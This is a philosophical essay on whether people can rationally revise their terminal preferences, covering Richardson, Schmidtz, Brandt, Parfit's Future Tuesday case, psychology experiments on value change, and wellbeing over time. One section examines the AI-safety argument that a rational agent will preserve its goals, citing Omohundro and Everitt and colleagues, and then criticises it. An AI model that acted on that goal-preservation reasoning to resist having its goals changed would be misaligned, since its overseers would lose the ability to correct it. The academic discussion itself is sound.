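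In a 1994 book, Henry Richardson proposed coherence as the criterion for revising what we want for its own sake. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and loyal to her friends, and a friend asks her to lie to an employer. She might redefine loyalty as standing by her friends in everything short of deceit, then check whether this fits with the rest of what she cares about. If it doesn't, she tries again, perhaps by adjusting what she means by honesty. No end is the foundation for the others, and all of them are open to revision. Richardson also rejects the premise that terminal preferences rest on nothing else, because he thinks they support one another. A Humean can accept a weaker version, in which someone gives her desire for leisure lower priority because it frustrates ambitions she cares about more, but this only ranks ends she already has.

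Fehige retells one of Richardson's examples. A politician plans to impress voters by showing how he helps the homeless. As he thinks the plan over, their condition begins to appal him, and he becomes disgusted by the idea of using them in his campaign. By the end he wants to help them whether or not he is elected. Richardson thinks the politician acquired a new final end by deliberating, but Fehige thinks the politician discovered an end he already had. On Fehige's account, wanting something is roughly being disposed to feel pleased at the thought of it when one imagines it fully, so the politician wanted to help before he had thought about it. Fehige asks what a desire could have consisted in if looking harder at its object were enough to end it.

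That is a good question about desires that vanish on inspection, but it's less telling about desires that appear. If the politician had walked past homeless people for years without a pang, most people would say that he didn't want to help them. Every such case counts as a "discovery" under Fehige's definition, so these cases can't be evidence for it. The definition would also be awkward for an actual-desire theorist to borrow. If people's actual desires include whatever they would warm to on fully imagining it, the theory moves much closer to the informed-desire theory, although Fehige requires only a full grasp of the thing itself, not of all the relevant facts.

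### How Kate came to love surgery

Schmidtz tries to show that ordinary means-end reasoning can lead to a new terminal preference. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants a career but has no idea what to do with her life. Schmidtz calls this a *maieutic* end (from the Greek for midwifery), an end she achieves by coming to have other ends. Kate concludes that becoming a surgeon would give her the career she wants, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

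Schmidtz argues that people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. This is his reply to the objection that if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, then she really wants the career, and surgery is still a means to it. He may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it's hardly plausible that he must therefore lose interest in writing when he retires.

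He also compares two versions of Kate. In one, she pursues surgery only for prestige, so she would lose her reason to be a surgeon if she stopped caring about prestige. In the other, she takes up surgery to fulfill her teenage aim of settling on a career. Once she has settled on one, she no longer has that aim to pursue, but she remains devoted to surgery.

A critic can point out that Kate has a broader aim, to find things to live for, which she never completely achieves, so surgery might still be a means to that. Schmidtz answers with the example of Kate's marriage. Kate once wanted to settle on a husband, and she did. If she were devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, then when he died in a car accident she would simply start looking again. She can't do that, because she had come to live for him in particular.

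This seems right, and it undermines the third premise. A person can start wanting something as a means to something else they want, and later want it independently of that earlier want.

Kate also needs a way to choose between careers, since any of them would end her search. Schmidtz suggests that she consider how much each would give her to live for. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never make her feel competent. An end can also be too easy. If a model ship took only a moment to assemble, there would be no point in building one. Satisfaction alone is a poor guide, because a chess champion may be content only because his devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. Schmidtz thinks that if no option stands out, it is rational to pick one and hope to grow into it.

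Schmidtz even argues that nobody has to take any end simply as given. People start out with a biological drive to survive, and finding things to live for strengthens their will to do so. Survival is then worth having as a means to those things, and is no longer just something they happen to want. This justification is circular, but he thinks the circle is harmless because each step is a factual claim about what helps bring about what.

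An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. Schmidtz says only that final ends can be rational *as choices*, not that they are rational in themselves. Fehige could add that an absorbing career is an excellent way to have more fulfilled desires. Kate's reasoning also led her only as far as medical school. She came to love surgery through years of habit, as Schmidtz allows when he describes love as "growing into a commitment, step by step". A pill that made her love surgery would have served her teenage purpose just as well. Her story does show that Russell was wrong to say that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends, because a person can have good reasons to acquire a new terminal preference. But Kate's reasons were about the benefits of having the preference, and they needn't be reasons to think surgery worth wanting for its own sake.

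### Confronting desires with the facts

Richard Brandt's *cognitive psychotherapy*, mentioned earlier as a version of the full-information standard, is also a procedure for changing desires. Brandt drew on the psychology of conditioning, according to which people acquire many desires and aversions by association and lose them when the association repeatedly fails. Suppose a woman dreads any job outside a university because her parents always spoke of business with contempt. In Brandt's procedure, she repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, when they bear on her choice. She pictures the actual work and colleagues, and remembers where the dread came from. Brandt calls the dread irrational if it fades and rational if it survives any amount of this treatment, even if it seems odd.

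Brandt allowed only facts and logic in the treatment, so nobody tells the woman what she ought to value. If it works, learning facts will have removed a terminal aversion without help from any other want. That wouldn't strictly contradict the instrumentalist's first premise, which is only that beliefs can't *produce* wants, but it would be strange if beliefs could remove wants and never produce them. The instrumentalist's best reply is probably that she was never averse to business as such, only to her parents' caricature of it.

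David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same fact can be represented vividly in more than one way, and that people's desires respond to the representation as well as to the fact. A couple who want a child could learn that newborn babies wake every few hours from a chart, or from a recording of one crying at three in the morning. They might still want a child after seeing the chart but not after hearing the recording. So unless someone specifies how to present the facts, there may be no definite answer to which desires would survive exposure to them. We could pick the presentation that leaves people with sensible desires, but we would first have to decide which desires are sensible.

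Allan Gibbard raised a related worry, that vivid exposure can change a desire without giving a reason to change it. Someone who pictured the stages of digestion at every meal might stop wanting to eat with friends, but he wouldn't have learned that anything was wrong with it. Brandt's procedure may well describe how some desires fade, but it doesn't distinguish those that fade because the person has understood something from those that just wear out.

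### Learning what is worth wanting

Elijah Millgram thinks people learn what to want much as they learn what to believe, from experience. He calls this *practical induction*. For example, a man who has never thought about sailing might try it because a neighbour needs a crew, enjoy the first four outings, and conclude that sailing is worth doing for its own sake. His enjoyment serves as evidence, as observation does in ordinary induction. According to Millgram, people need to be able to learn this way because surprises can make their existing desires "suddenly obsolete". He therefore denies the second premise, that reasoning to a new want has to start from an old one.

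Fehige replies first that the man already wanted to sail, in the sense that he would have been pleased at the prospect if he had managed to imagine it vividly. This is the politician's case again, and it's even harder to believe of a man who had never thought about sailing. Fehige's second reply is that if coming to love sailing is good for the man, instrumentalists will recommend it too, since they favour any change that leads to more fulfilled desire. This reply is better, but it assumes that a person's good consists in fulfilled desire. Millgram's account fits more naturally with the evidential reading of the inference from wants to good. If the man has *learned* that sailing is worth wanting, it was presumably worth wanting before he wanted it. Someone who prefers the constitutive reading could say he has learned only that he is the kind of person who will go on liking it.

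In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a value before they can fully appreciate it. One of her examples is a student in a music appreciation class who can't yet hear what is so good about classical music but suspects she is missing something. She makes herself keep listening, perhaps by promising herself chocolate at the end of a symphony. A student who only wanted a good grade would stop when the course ended, but this student is listening for a reason she can't yet state properly and will be able to state only if she succeeds. Callard calls this a *proleptic* reason.

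An instrumentalist will say that the student already has a suitable want, such as a desire to appreciate music, and that listening is a means to it. Callard thinks such a desire has too little content to be what the student is aiming at. If she got only what she now imagines, such as a pleasant feeling during slow movements, she would later see that it wasn't what she had been after. Her future self will understand what she was aiming at better than she does now. Kate, by contrast, understood perfectly well what it would be to have a career.

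Callard's description seems true of how people come to love difficult things. But a recruit to a cult may also feel that he is missing something, work hard to see what the members see, and succeed. His progress would feel to him much as the student's feels to her. To say that only one of them has learned something, we need a view about whether there was anything there to appreciate, and the process of aspiration doesn't supply one.

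### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit devised an example to test whether wanting something for its own sake could be irrational in itself, however the person came to want it. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs or theory about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational because it depends on an arbitrary distinction between pains that are otherwise alike.

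Some instrumentalists can agree that the man chooses badly. On Tuesday he will strongly want the pain to stop, and Fehige is willing to count future desires along with present ones. Instrumentalists who count both can condemn the man's plans without judging his ends. The example is harder for those who think that only a person's present desires give him reasons.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a paper in which Sharon Street defends the man. She distinguishes two ways of filling in the story. If his preferences change at midnight, he works against himself, scheming all week to put his pain on Tuesday and then trying on Tuesday to undo the scheme. In the other version, he stays indifferent on Tuesdays too. Street calls this second man Indy and asks us to imagine that every Tuesday he feels detached from pain, rather like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals,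 so he doesn't suffer from it in the usual way. Described this way, he doesn't seem irrational.

The reply in *Against a Defense* is that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If his captors locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. What he cares about is whether pain will make him suffer. To test for the real thing, we should offer him a choice:

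1. On Tuesday, a machine will give him the full experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses moderate suffering on Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses intense suffering on Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

Someone could still insist that the man who chooses agony on Tuesday is merely strange, but an argument of Fehige's would rule him out as impossible. Fehige argues that nobody can properly imagine a pleasant experience without feeling some of the pleasure, so everyone wants pleasure to some extent. By the same reasoning, anyone who properly imagined Tuesday's agony would find the thought painful and so want to avoid the agony. But people seem able to imagine agony well without feeling any.

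The example is good evidence that at least one possible terminal preference is irrational, which is enough to refute unrestricted instrumentalism. But it gives little support for criticizing other ends, because the man's fault is that he treats like cases differently for no reason, and few real preferences have that fault. If Ana would rather play the piano than carve spoons, she isn't treating like cases differently, so a rule against arbitrary distinctions gives her no reason to change.

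### Would a rational agent ever change its goals?

In online discussions of terminal goals, people often argue that a rational agent would never change them:

1. A rational agent does whatever best serves the goals it has now.
2. If it gives up a goal, it will stop working towards that goal, which makes success less likely.
3. So giving up the goal counts as a failure by the standards the agent has now.
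4. So a rational agent will not give up its goals.

The argument comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues recount Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that any intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates the idea with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which begins to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be better. If it judges by how many paperclips there will be, it will keep its goal.

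Suppose Ana's only terminal preference is to play the piano well, and someone offers her a pill that would make her want to paint instead. Let her playing well in ten years' time have a utility of 1 and any other outcome a utility of 0. If she refuses the pill, she has a 0.8 chance of playing well. If she takes it, she will stop practising, and the chance falls to 0.1. By her present preferences,

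EU(refuse) = 0.8

EU(take the pill) = 0.1

so she should refuse. But suppose that she has more talent for painting, and would have a 0.95 chance of painting well. If she scores each future by the preferences she would have in it, then

EU(refuse) = 0.8

EU(take the pill) = 0.95

and she should take it. Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this point for artificial agents. The ability to rewrite its own goals is harmless in an agent if and only if the agent foresees the effects of doing so and judges the future by the goals it has now. An agent that used its later goals as the standard might well switch to something easier.

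Fehige recommends switching to desires that are easier to fulfill, within limits. The argument for preserving one's goals gives the opposite advice, though both views treat reason as a means of satisfying desires. Fehige's reasoner wants her desires fulfilled, whatever they turn out to be, while the goal-preserving agent wants the particular things it wants now. The idea of means-end reasoning doesn't settle which advice to follow.

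Even an agent that judges everything by its present goals might sometimes serve them better by changing them. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that alters its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. So the argument could show at most that an agent will not change its goals unless the change serves its present ones.

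Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even this. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to whatever goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Before Ana gives up the piano, she is practising as she should. Afterwards, playing well is no longer her goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. She therefore never breaks the rule. Many philosophers already read the rule in a way that suits this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who intends an end but not the necessary means can satisfy the rule equally well by taking the means or by dropping the end.

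The argument works best when a person just stops wanting something. It is less convincing for the pill, because Ana would have to swallow it while she still wanted to play the piano and knew what the pill would do. That looks like acting against a goal she has, as throwing away her only piano would.

This difference matters when people apply the goal-preservation argument to themselves, because the argument is about whether an agent would *choose* to change its goals, and people seldom face that choice. Ana's idea of playing well changed while she was thinking about music, and the politician set out to plan a campaign. A person who reconsiders an end doesn't usually have a fixed list of goals by which to judge the result, and she may not know which of her wants are terminal. She may also want, for its own sake, to care about things worth caring about, in which case dropping a worthless aim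 is a success by her present standards.

People protect some of their terminal preferences but not others. Schmidtz observes that if Ulysses expected the Sirens to destroy his desire for broccoli, he would shrug and plan to eat something else, but because he expects them to destroy his desire to survive, he has himself tied to the mast. Ulysses presumably wants broccoli only for as long as he likes it, while he wants to survive however he feels when he hears the Sirens. Most people would also refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children. But protecting a desire doesn't show that it is beyond criticism. A fanatic might refuse to read the other side's books for the same reason that Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, and he would be protecting his goal whether or not it was worth having.

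## Does reflection change people's basic values in practice?

Kate the surgeon and Ana the pianist are fictional, so we can't learn from their stories how often reflection leads real people to revise their ends. Psychologists have tried to change people's values in experiments since 1966, and they can usually shift people's questionnaire answers modestly. There is much less evidence that these experiments change what people want for its own sake, or that reflection causes the shift.

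### What the questionnaires measure

Milton Rokeach, the social psychologist who started this research at Michigan State University, thought that a person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values determine the attitudes. He called desirable end states, such as equality or a world of beauty, *terminal values*, and desirable ways of behaving, such as being honest, *instrumental values*. In his experiments, people ranked 18 values by importance.

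Rokeach's terminal values aren't the same as terminal preferences. Someone who tells the truth for its own sake has a terminal preference for honesty, but Rokeach classes honesty as an instrumental value. Equality is one of his terminal values, but someone might rank it near the top only because she thinks unequal countries are violent.

Most recent experiments use questionnaires by Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into ten types, such as power, security and benevolence (care for the people close to you). He arranges the types in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of measuring these values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the Portrait Value Questionnaire,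 they read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate how similar they are to each one.

Neither questionnaire asks why people care about a value. Schwartz's power type, for example, includes wealth, which Aristotle considered merely useful. Psychologists also often define values as beliefs about what is desirable, and a person can believe that equality is desirable without much wanting it. The ten types are also very broad. Ana's wish to play the piano well would come under something like "creativity", so she could give up the piano for painting without changing any of her answers, even though her terminal preference would have changed completely.

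### Confronting people with their own rankings

Rokeach's best-known method is *self-confrontation*. Students rank the values. The experimenter then shows them a table of other students' rankings and points out what it suggests, for instance that students who rank freedom far above equality may care more about their own freedom than about other people's. Rokeach thought that people have inconsistencies like this without noticing them, and that when they do notice one, they become dissatisfied with themselves and change their values to relieve the feeling.

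Students who went through the procedure were more likely than a control group to reorder freedom and equality, and Rokeach reported changes that lasted about a year. In *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen used a persuasive message to raise students' rankings of "a world of beauty" and found that the rise remained a month later.

If Rokeach was right about the cause, this resembles Henry Richardson's way of revising ends to make them coherent. But a student who ranks equality higher because she dislikes feeling selfish may want equality for the sake of her self-image. Or she may simply have moved her ranking closer to those of the other students in the table. Some psychologists thought identifying with an admired group was enough to produce the effect.

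*The great American values test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes an attempt to influence beliefs and behaviour through television. A broadcast reaches people who aren't students and who have no experimenter in the room to please. But people choose what to watch and whether to finish it, so viewers may differ from non-viewers before the programme starts. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a town that receives the programme with one that doesn't, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of viewers' own reflection from the influence of the presenters.

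An experiment in Cardiff suggests that other people can strongly influence a person's values. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues had 175 students rank 16 values. A control group then memorized terms from a passage about the brain, while the other students compared their rankings with a supposed average for their university, which the researchers had invented. Depending on the group, their peers supposedly cared most about other people's welfare, personal success, excitement and independence, or tradition. These students read an explanation of why their peers held these values and wrote one of their own, though most just paraphrased what they had read.

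Everyone then ranked 16 new values. In the group whose supposed peers cared most about others, values such as forgiveness and social justice came 2.3 places higher on average than similar values had the first time, and values such as wealth and authority came 2.6 places lower. In the control group, neither kind of value moved by more than 0.3 of a place. In the group whose supposed peers prized success, the rankings shifted about as far in the opposite direction.

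Because the second list was new, the students couldn't copy the ranking they had seen, and only nine of them suspected that the experiment was about changing values. But a student who has read that her peers prize loyalty and equality can easily guess where they would put social justice. It's also hard to believe that the students were working out what mattered to them, since wealth moved up or down in their rankings depending on which invented table they saw. Maio and colleagues didn't test them again later, so the new rankings may not have lasted beyond the session.

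### Asking people for their reasons

Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, tested reflection more directly. In three experiments with 359 students in total, they asked some students to analyse their reasons for caring about values such as helpfulness and equality, and others to give reasons for liking or disliking various drinks. The students who analysed their values had no peers to imitate and no set conclusion to defend, but their ratings of those values still changed unless the experimenters had given them supporting arguments. Maio and Olson concluded that many values are truisms, which nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions, so people have few arguments ready to support them.

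This is some of the best evidence that reflection alone has an effect. It is less clear that reflection changed a terminal preference, because people may rate a value partly by how well they have just argued for it. In the last experiment, Maio and Olson found that the new ratings predicted relevant attitudes less well than the old ones, but only among "high self-monitors", people who readily adjust their behaviour to suit the people around them. If these students had really come to care about different things, we would expect their attitudes to fit the new ratings better than the old ones.

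Reflection can also make a value harder to dislodge. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, describe an experiment in which students wrote down arguments for or against equality and then answered an essay attacking it. They ended up rating equality as more important than a control group did, by 0.57 of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.5 medium-sized.)

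The review also covers an experiment by Hirose that comes close to what informed-desire theorists recommend. Hirose asked people to imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values. They rated the values as more important immediately afterwards, but three months later the increase remained for only three of them: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at the time had reinforced the last two. If so, politics may have contributed as much as the exercise to the changes that lasted.

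### Half an hour on helping others

In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) designed a 30-minute exercise to strengthen benevolence values and tested it in three experiments with 142 undergraduates. Students read about the benefits of focusing on others, went through a checklist of common helpful acts, described a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. The control group did similar tasks about how flexible personality is.

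The exercise raised benevolence values among American students and then among Israeli students, who also became more willing to volunteer. In the last experiment, the increase lasted at least four weeks. Russo and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.53 of a standard deviation soon after the exercise and 0.43 four weeks later.

A passing mood wouldn't last four weeks, and volunteering takes more effort than ticking a box. But the students may have agreed to help to please people who had just spent half an hour praising helpfulness. And if the benefits they read about included benefits to the helper, some may have come to believe that kindness would make them happier, and valued it for that reason.

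Arieli and colleagues conclude that values can change without fictitious feedback or information about social norms. According to Russo and colleagues, however, the students also read what percentage of people do things for others, which was meant to show that people are kinder than most of us realize. That percentage is information about a social norm. Writing an essay on one side of a question is also closer to advocacy than to open-minded reflection.

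Russo and colleagues found 25 experiments on changing values, in 14 articles published from 1998 to 2019. The effects were generally small to medium. Most participants were students, and most of the experiments tried to increase concern for others, a change people would expect an experimenter to approve of. Only two experiments checked whether the change from a short exercise lasted for weeks. Journals are also less likely to publish experiments that find no effect.

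Several of these experiments involved hardly any reflection. In one, students in China who were familiar with both Chinese and Western culture looked at ten pictures associated with one or the other, and their values shifted by about 0.4 of a standard deviation in the expected direction. In another, German teenagers watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* and afterwards gave more importance to the welfare of all people and nature, and less to tradition and security. Bardi and Goodwin have proposed that values can change automatically, when something in a person's surroundings brings a value to mind, or through effort, when the person reconsiders their priorities. Since ten pictures can move people's ratings nearly as much as half an hour of writing, a change in ratings isn't a sign that people have reconsidered their priorities.

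### Values over decades

Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, one of which followed about 200 highly educated peace activists for 18 years, starting when they were 28 on average. The activists' differences from one another were fairly stable. Those who rated a value higher than others did tended to do so again in the next round, three or four years later, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. The largest steady change was in conservation values such as politeness and social order, which rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Slightly over 40 percent of the variation in ratings came from differences in the same person's ratings between rounds, but steady trends explained only about 3 to 6 percent of the variation. Some of the remaining variation within individuals was probably noise, since people don't answer a questionnaire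 exactly the same way twice.

The other survey covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016, though most answered only two or three times. Conservation values rose here too, while openness to change fell. The survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, and openness by asking about travel and fulfilling one's potential. These questions come closer to measuring terminal preferences than questions about "social order" do, because many people want children for their own sake. People unsurprisingly care more about having a family at 45 than at 21.

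In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen and colleagues (2022) followed Dutch adults for 12 years and found the most change among the youngest. They cite Schwartz's three likely causes of change in adults: upheavals such as war, physical ageing, and life events such as marrying or becoming a parent. A new parent may think hard about what matters, but she also loses sleep, meets other parents and falls in love with the baby. Surveys that collect ratings every few years can't show which of these changed her values.

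### Do people expect their values to change?

People of all ages seem to think they have already done most of their changing. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked 2,717 adults to rate ten values. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others gave the ratings they expected to give in ten years. Thirty-year-olds, for example, predicted less change than 40-year-olds recalled. This gap was smaller among older people but still present in those over 50. A separate study of 7,130 adults found a similar gap for favourite music, food and hobbies.

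If this is right, a person's confidence that her present terminal preferences are permanent is weak evidence that they are. But Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that Quoidbach and colleagues never checked anyone's predictions. Older people may also exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule out such exaggeration with data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.52. Among their own participants, the correlation was 0.51 between present and recalled personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. A higher correlation means less change, so people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. Quoidbach and colleagues had no such check for values.

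Jarrett also objects that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Ana thinks her rating of security will change by two points over the next decade, with a rise and a fall equally likely. If someone asks what her rating will be, her best single guess is today's rating, so she will seem to predict no change. Quoidbach and colleagues found the same gap when they asked 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person". That question avoids Jarrett's objection because it doesn't ask for a direction, but the result doesn't show that the gap in values has the same explanation.

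Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed the same people over time and included values among the things they measured. On average, people underestimated both how much they would change and how much they had changed. This is the best answer to the worry that people remember changing more than they did, because it suggests that they generally don't.

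The illusion isn't universal, though. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019) reports that British participants expected their values to change less than they recalled them changing, while Chinese participants expected and recalled similar amounts. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) points to American data in which most people predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or expected too much change, although life satisfaction is not a value.

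People can also be wrong about the direction of change. In *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) found that British students expected to care more in future about helpfulness and equality, and also about power and wealth. But when one of these groups of values becomes more important to someone, the other usually becomes less important.

### What a better experiment would need

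Suppose researchers want to know whether reflection can lead people to care about hens' suffering for its own sake. They could assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | What participants do | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read about an unrelated subject | Starting point for the other groups |
| Facts | Read about how farmers keep hens | Against the control group: the effect of information |
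| Facts and reflection | Read the same text, then privately write down considerations on both sides | Against the facts group: the effect of reflection |
| Facts and peers | Read the same text, then see how highly other people rank animal welfare | Against the facts group: the effect of social pressure |

Writing on both sides matters because participants can infer from a one-sided essay which answer the researchers want. The researchers would also need to measure more than ratings. Some months later, a charity with no visible connection to the experiment could ask all the participants for money. Donating would require them to give something up, and they would have no experimenter to please.

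The researchers would still have to rule out the possibility that people gave more because their beliefs about means had changed. Someone might give money because she thinks that contented hens lay safer eggs. The researchers could ask the charity to tell half of the participants, truthfully, that its work makes no difference to the safety of the eggs, and see whether they give less. This is a version of Aristotle's test for what we choose for its own sake. If people in the reflection group still gave more after hearing this, the researchers could reasonably conclude that reflection had affected what they wanted for its own sake. Fehige could still reply that they had wanted it all along, but he would have to explain why the facts alone hadn't revealed the want.

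If reflection added 0.2 of a standard deviation to the effect of the facts, such an experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The largest experiment that Russo and colleagues reviewed had 276 participants in total.

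## When preferences change, which ones decide what is good for you?

In 1982, Richard Brandt wrote that the "fundamental difficulty" for desire theories is that desires change. Heathwood quotes his explanation that a person may now want something that he didn't want before and "will wish had not happened, if it does happen, in the future". Anyone who infers his good from his terminal preferences has to decide which of these attitudes counts.

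Heathwood describes a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday. As the day approaches, his interests change, and by that morning he is strongly averse to going. If he wanted the jump for its own sake and won't regret missing it, it seems best for him to stay on the ground, however much he used to want to jump.

### Rules about timing

The simplest rule is that a person's good at any time depends on the desires he has at that time. This gives the right answer on the man's fortieth birthday. But when he was thirty, it implied that jumping at forty would be good for him, so whether the same jump counts as good depends on when we ask. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, considers this a big drawback. If a young woman prefers her adventurous life to the quiet one she expects later, but prefers the quiet life once she is old, the rule gives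 no stable answer to whether her life has got better or worse.

R. M. Hare avoided this problem by counting only "now-for-now" and "then-for-then" preferences, which are preferences about the time when the person has them. The man's desire at thirty was about a day ten years off, so Hare would not count it. Heathwood's 2005 theory also excludes it, because it requires that a person still want the thing when he gets it.

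Hare's rule also excludes every wish about what happens after death. A woman who wants her family to bury her at sea can't still want it at the funeral. Parfit points out that some desires are *conditional on their own persistence*, meaning that the person wants the thing only if he will still want it when the time comes. The skydiver's desire was presumably like this, but the woman's isn't, since she knows she will be dead. People who think the burial would benefit her may therefore prefer a rule that ignores only past desires of the conditional kind.

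Another option is to count every desire a person ever has. Suppose the man's desire to jump had a strength of 5 and lasted twenty years, while his dread of jumping has a strength of 9 and has lasted a week. If we multiply each desire's strength by its duration in years, the old desire comes to 5 × 20 = 100 and the dread to 9 × 1/52, or about 0.2. He should then jump for his own good, which is hard to believe. Ignoring duration gives the right answer here, but only because the dread happens to be stronger than the old desire was.

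If the man would spend years strongly regretting that he hadn't jumped, Heathwood thinks it may have been in his interest to force himself. Hare's rule excludes this regret because it is about an earlier time. Heathwood therefore considers an asymmetrical rule that counts desires about the present and the past but not the future. He suggests this is because people can often be aware that a desire about the present or the past has come true, but can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future. This is a good explanation only for someone who already thinks that awareness matters, which critics of the awareness filter deny.

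### Rupina's advance directive

Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a harder case. Rupina wrote an advance directive, a document stating her medical wishes for when she could no longer decide. It said that if she developed Alzheimer's disease, she should not be treated for any potentially fatal condition. She knew that some people with dementia are content, but she disliked the thought of her life ending in dementia. She now has the disease, is happy most of the time, and has told her caregivers that she is afraid of dying. If she caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably save her.

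Rupina's old wish wasn't conditional on its own persistence, since she wrote the directive for a time when her mind would have changed. The rules apply to the three cases as follows, assuming that the skydiver has no regrets:

| Which desires count | Is jumping at forty good for him? | Is burial at sea good for her? | Is going without antibiotics good for Rupina? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the person has when we ask | Yes at thirty, no at forty | Yes while she lives, no afterwards | Yes when she wrote the directive, no now |
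| Those about the time at which the person has them | No | No | No |
| Present ones, and past ones not conditional on their own persistence | No | Yes | Depends on the strength of the old wish |
| All of them | Depends on strength, and perhaps duration | Yes | Depends on strength, and perhaps duration |

Ronald Dworkin and Jeff McMahan think dying would be best for someone in Rupina's position. Hawkins thinks it would be best for Rupina to live. Hawkins leaves open whether caregivers should still follow the directive out of respect for Rupina's choice, since that is a question of autonomy rather than of Rupina's good.

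One possible defense of the old wish is that Rupina was competent when she formed it. Hawkins replies that people can carefully choose a life and then find that it does them no good by their own standards. Others treat the case as a conflict between an earlier Rupina and a later one. Hawkins tests this with the example of Fariya, who spends years writing poetry and wants above all to publish it, then decides to become a literary critic instead. Critics in her world don't take published poets seriously, so she is now glad that her poems never appeared. A friend who published them would harm her. In deciding not to publish them, the friend would treat the young poet's wishes as irrelevant, rather than weigh them and find them too weak.

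Dworkin's own argument is more persuasive. He thinks a life can be good or bad as a whole, much as the last scene of a play affects the entire play, and that Rupina's wish shows what kind of ending would suit the life she had made. He can treat Fariya differently, because she deliberately gave up her ambition while Rupina merely forgot hers. Hawkins answers with an argument about time:

1. Whatever is good for a person is good for her at some time.
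2. Something is good in itself for her at a time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it.
3. Rupina, as she is now, would not respond positively to being left to die.
4. So being left to die is not good in itself for her now.

Hawkins calls the second premise the *nonalienness principle*. It is close to Railton's internalism, but it concerns the person exactly as she is, not as she would be with better information. The argument doesn't rule out that following the directive benefits the Rupina who wrote it, as Dorsey's view of past benefits would allow. But the same reasoning would give Fariya's friend a reason to publish the poems.

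The first premise is more controversial. Bykvist imagines someone who finishes her life's work and falls into a coma just before it is published. He thinks the publication adds something to her life as a whole without making any period of it better. On this view, following Rupina's directive could improve her life as a whole even though it is bad for her now. Bykvist admits that he hasn't worked out how to weigh such gains. Hawkins finds the idea of a benefit that comes at no particular time "really incredibly odd", and it is easier to believe that Rupina's present enjoyment and fear affect her well-being.

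For particular periods of a life, Bykvist agrees with Hawkins that only the person's attitudes at the time matter. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, disagrees. She assigns numbers to the example of youth and old age:

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitude when young | 10 | −5 |
| Her attitude when old | −3 | 7 |

Bykvist counts only the numbers on the diagonal, so the woman's youth scores 10 and her old age 7. Moreno objects that if the young woman minds that her old age will be quiet, this should count against how well off she is when young. To find how well off she is at each time, we can add across the rows, which gives 10 − 5 = 5 for her youth and −3 + 7 = 4 for her old age. We could also ask how good each period is for her, given everything she ever feels about it. Adding down the columns gives 10 − 3 = 7 for her youth and −5 + 7 = 2 for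 her old age. Moreno thinks both questions are legitimate. Both sets of answers add up to 9 for her whole life.

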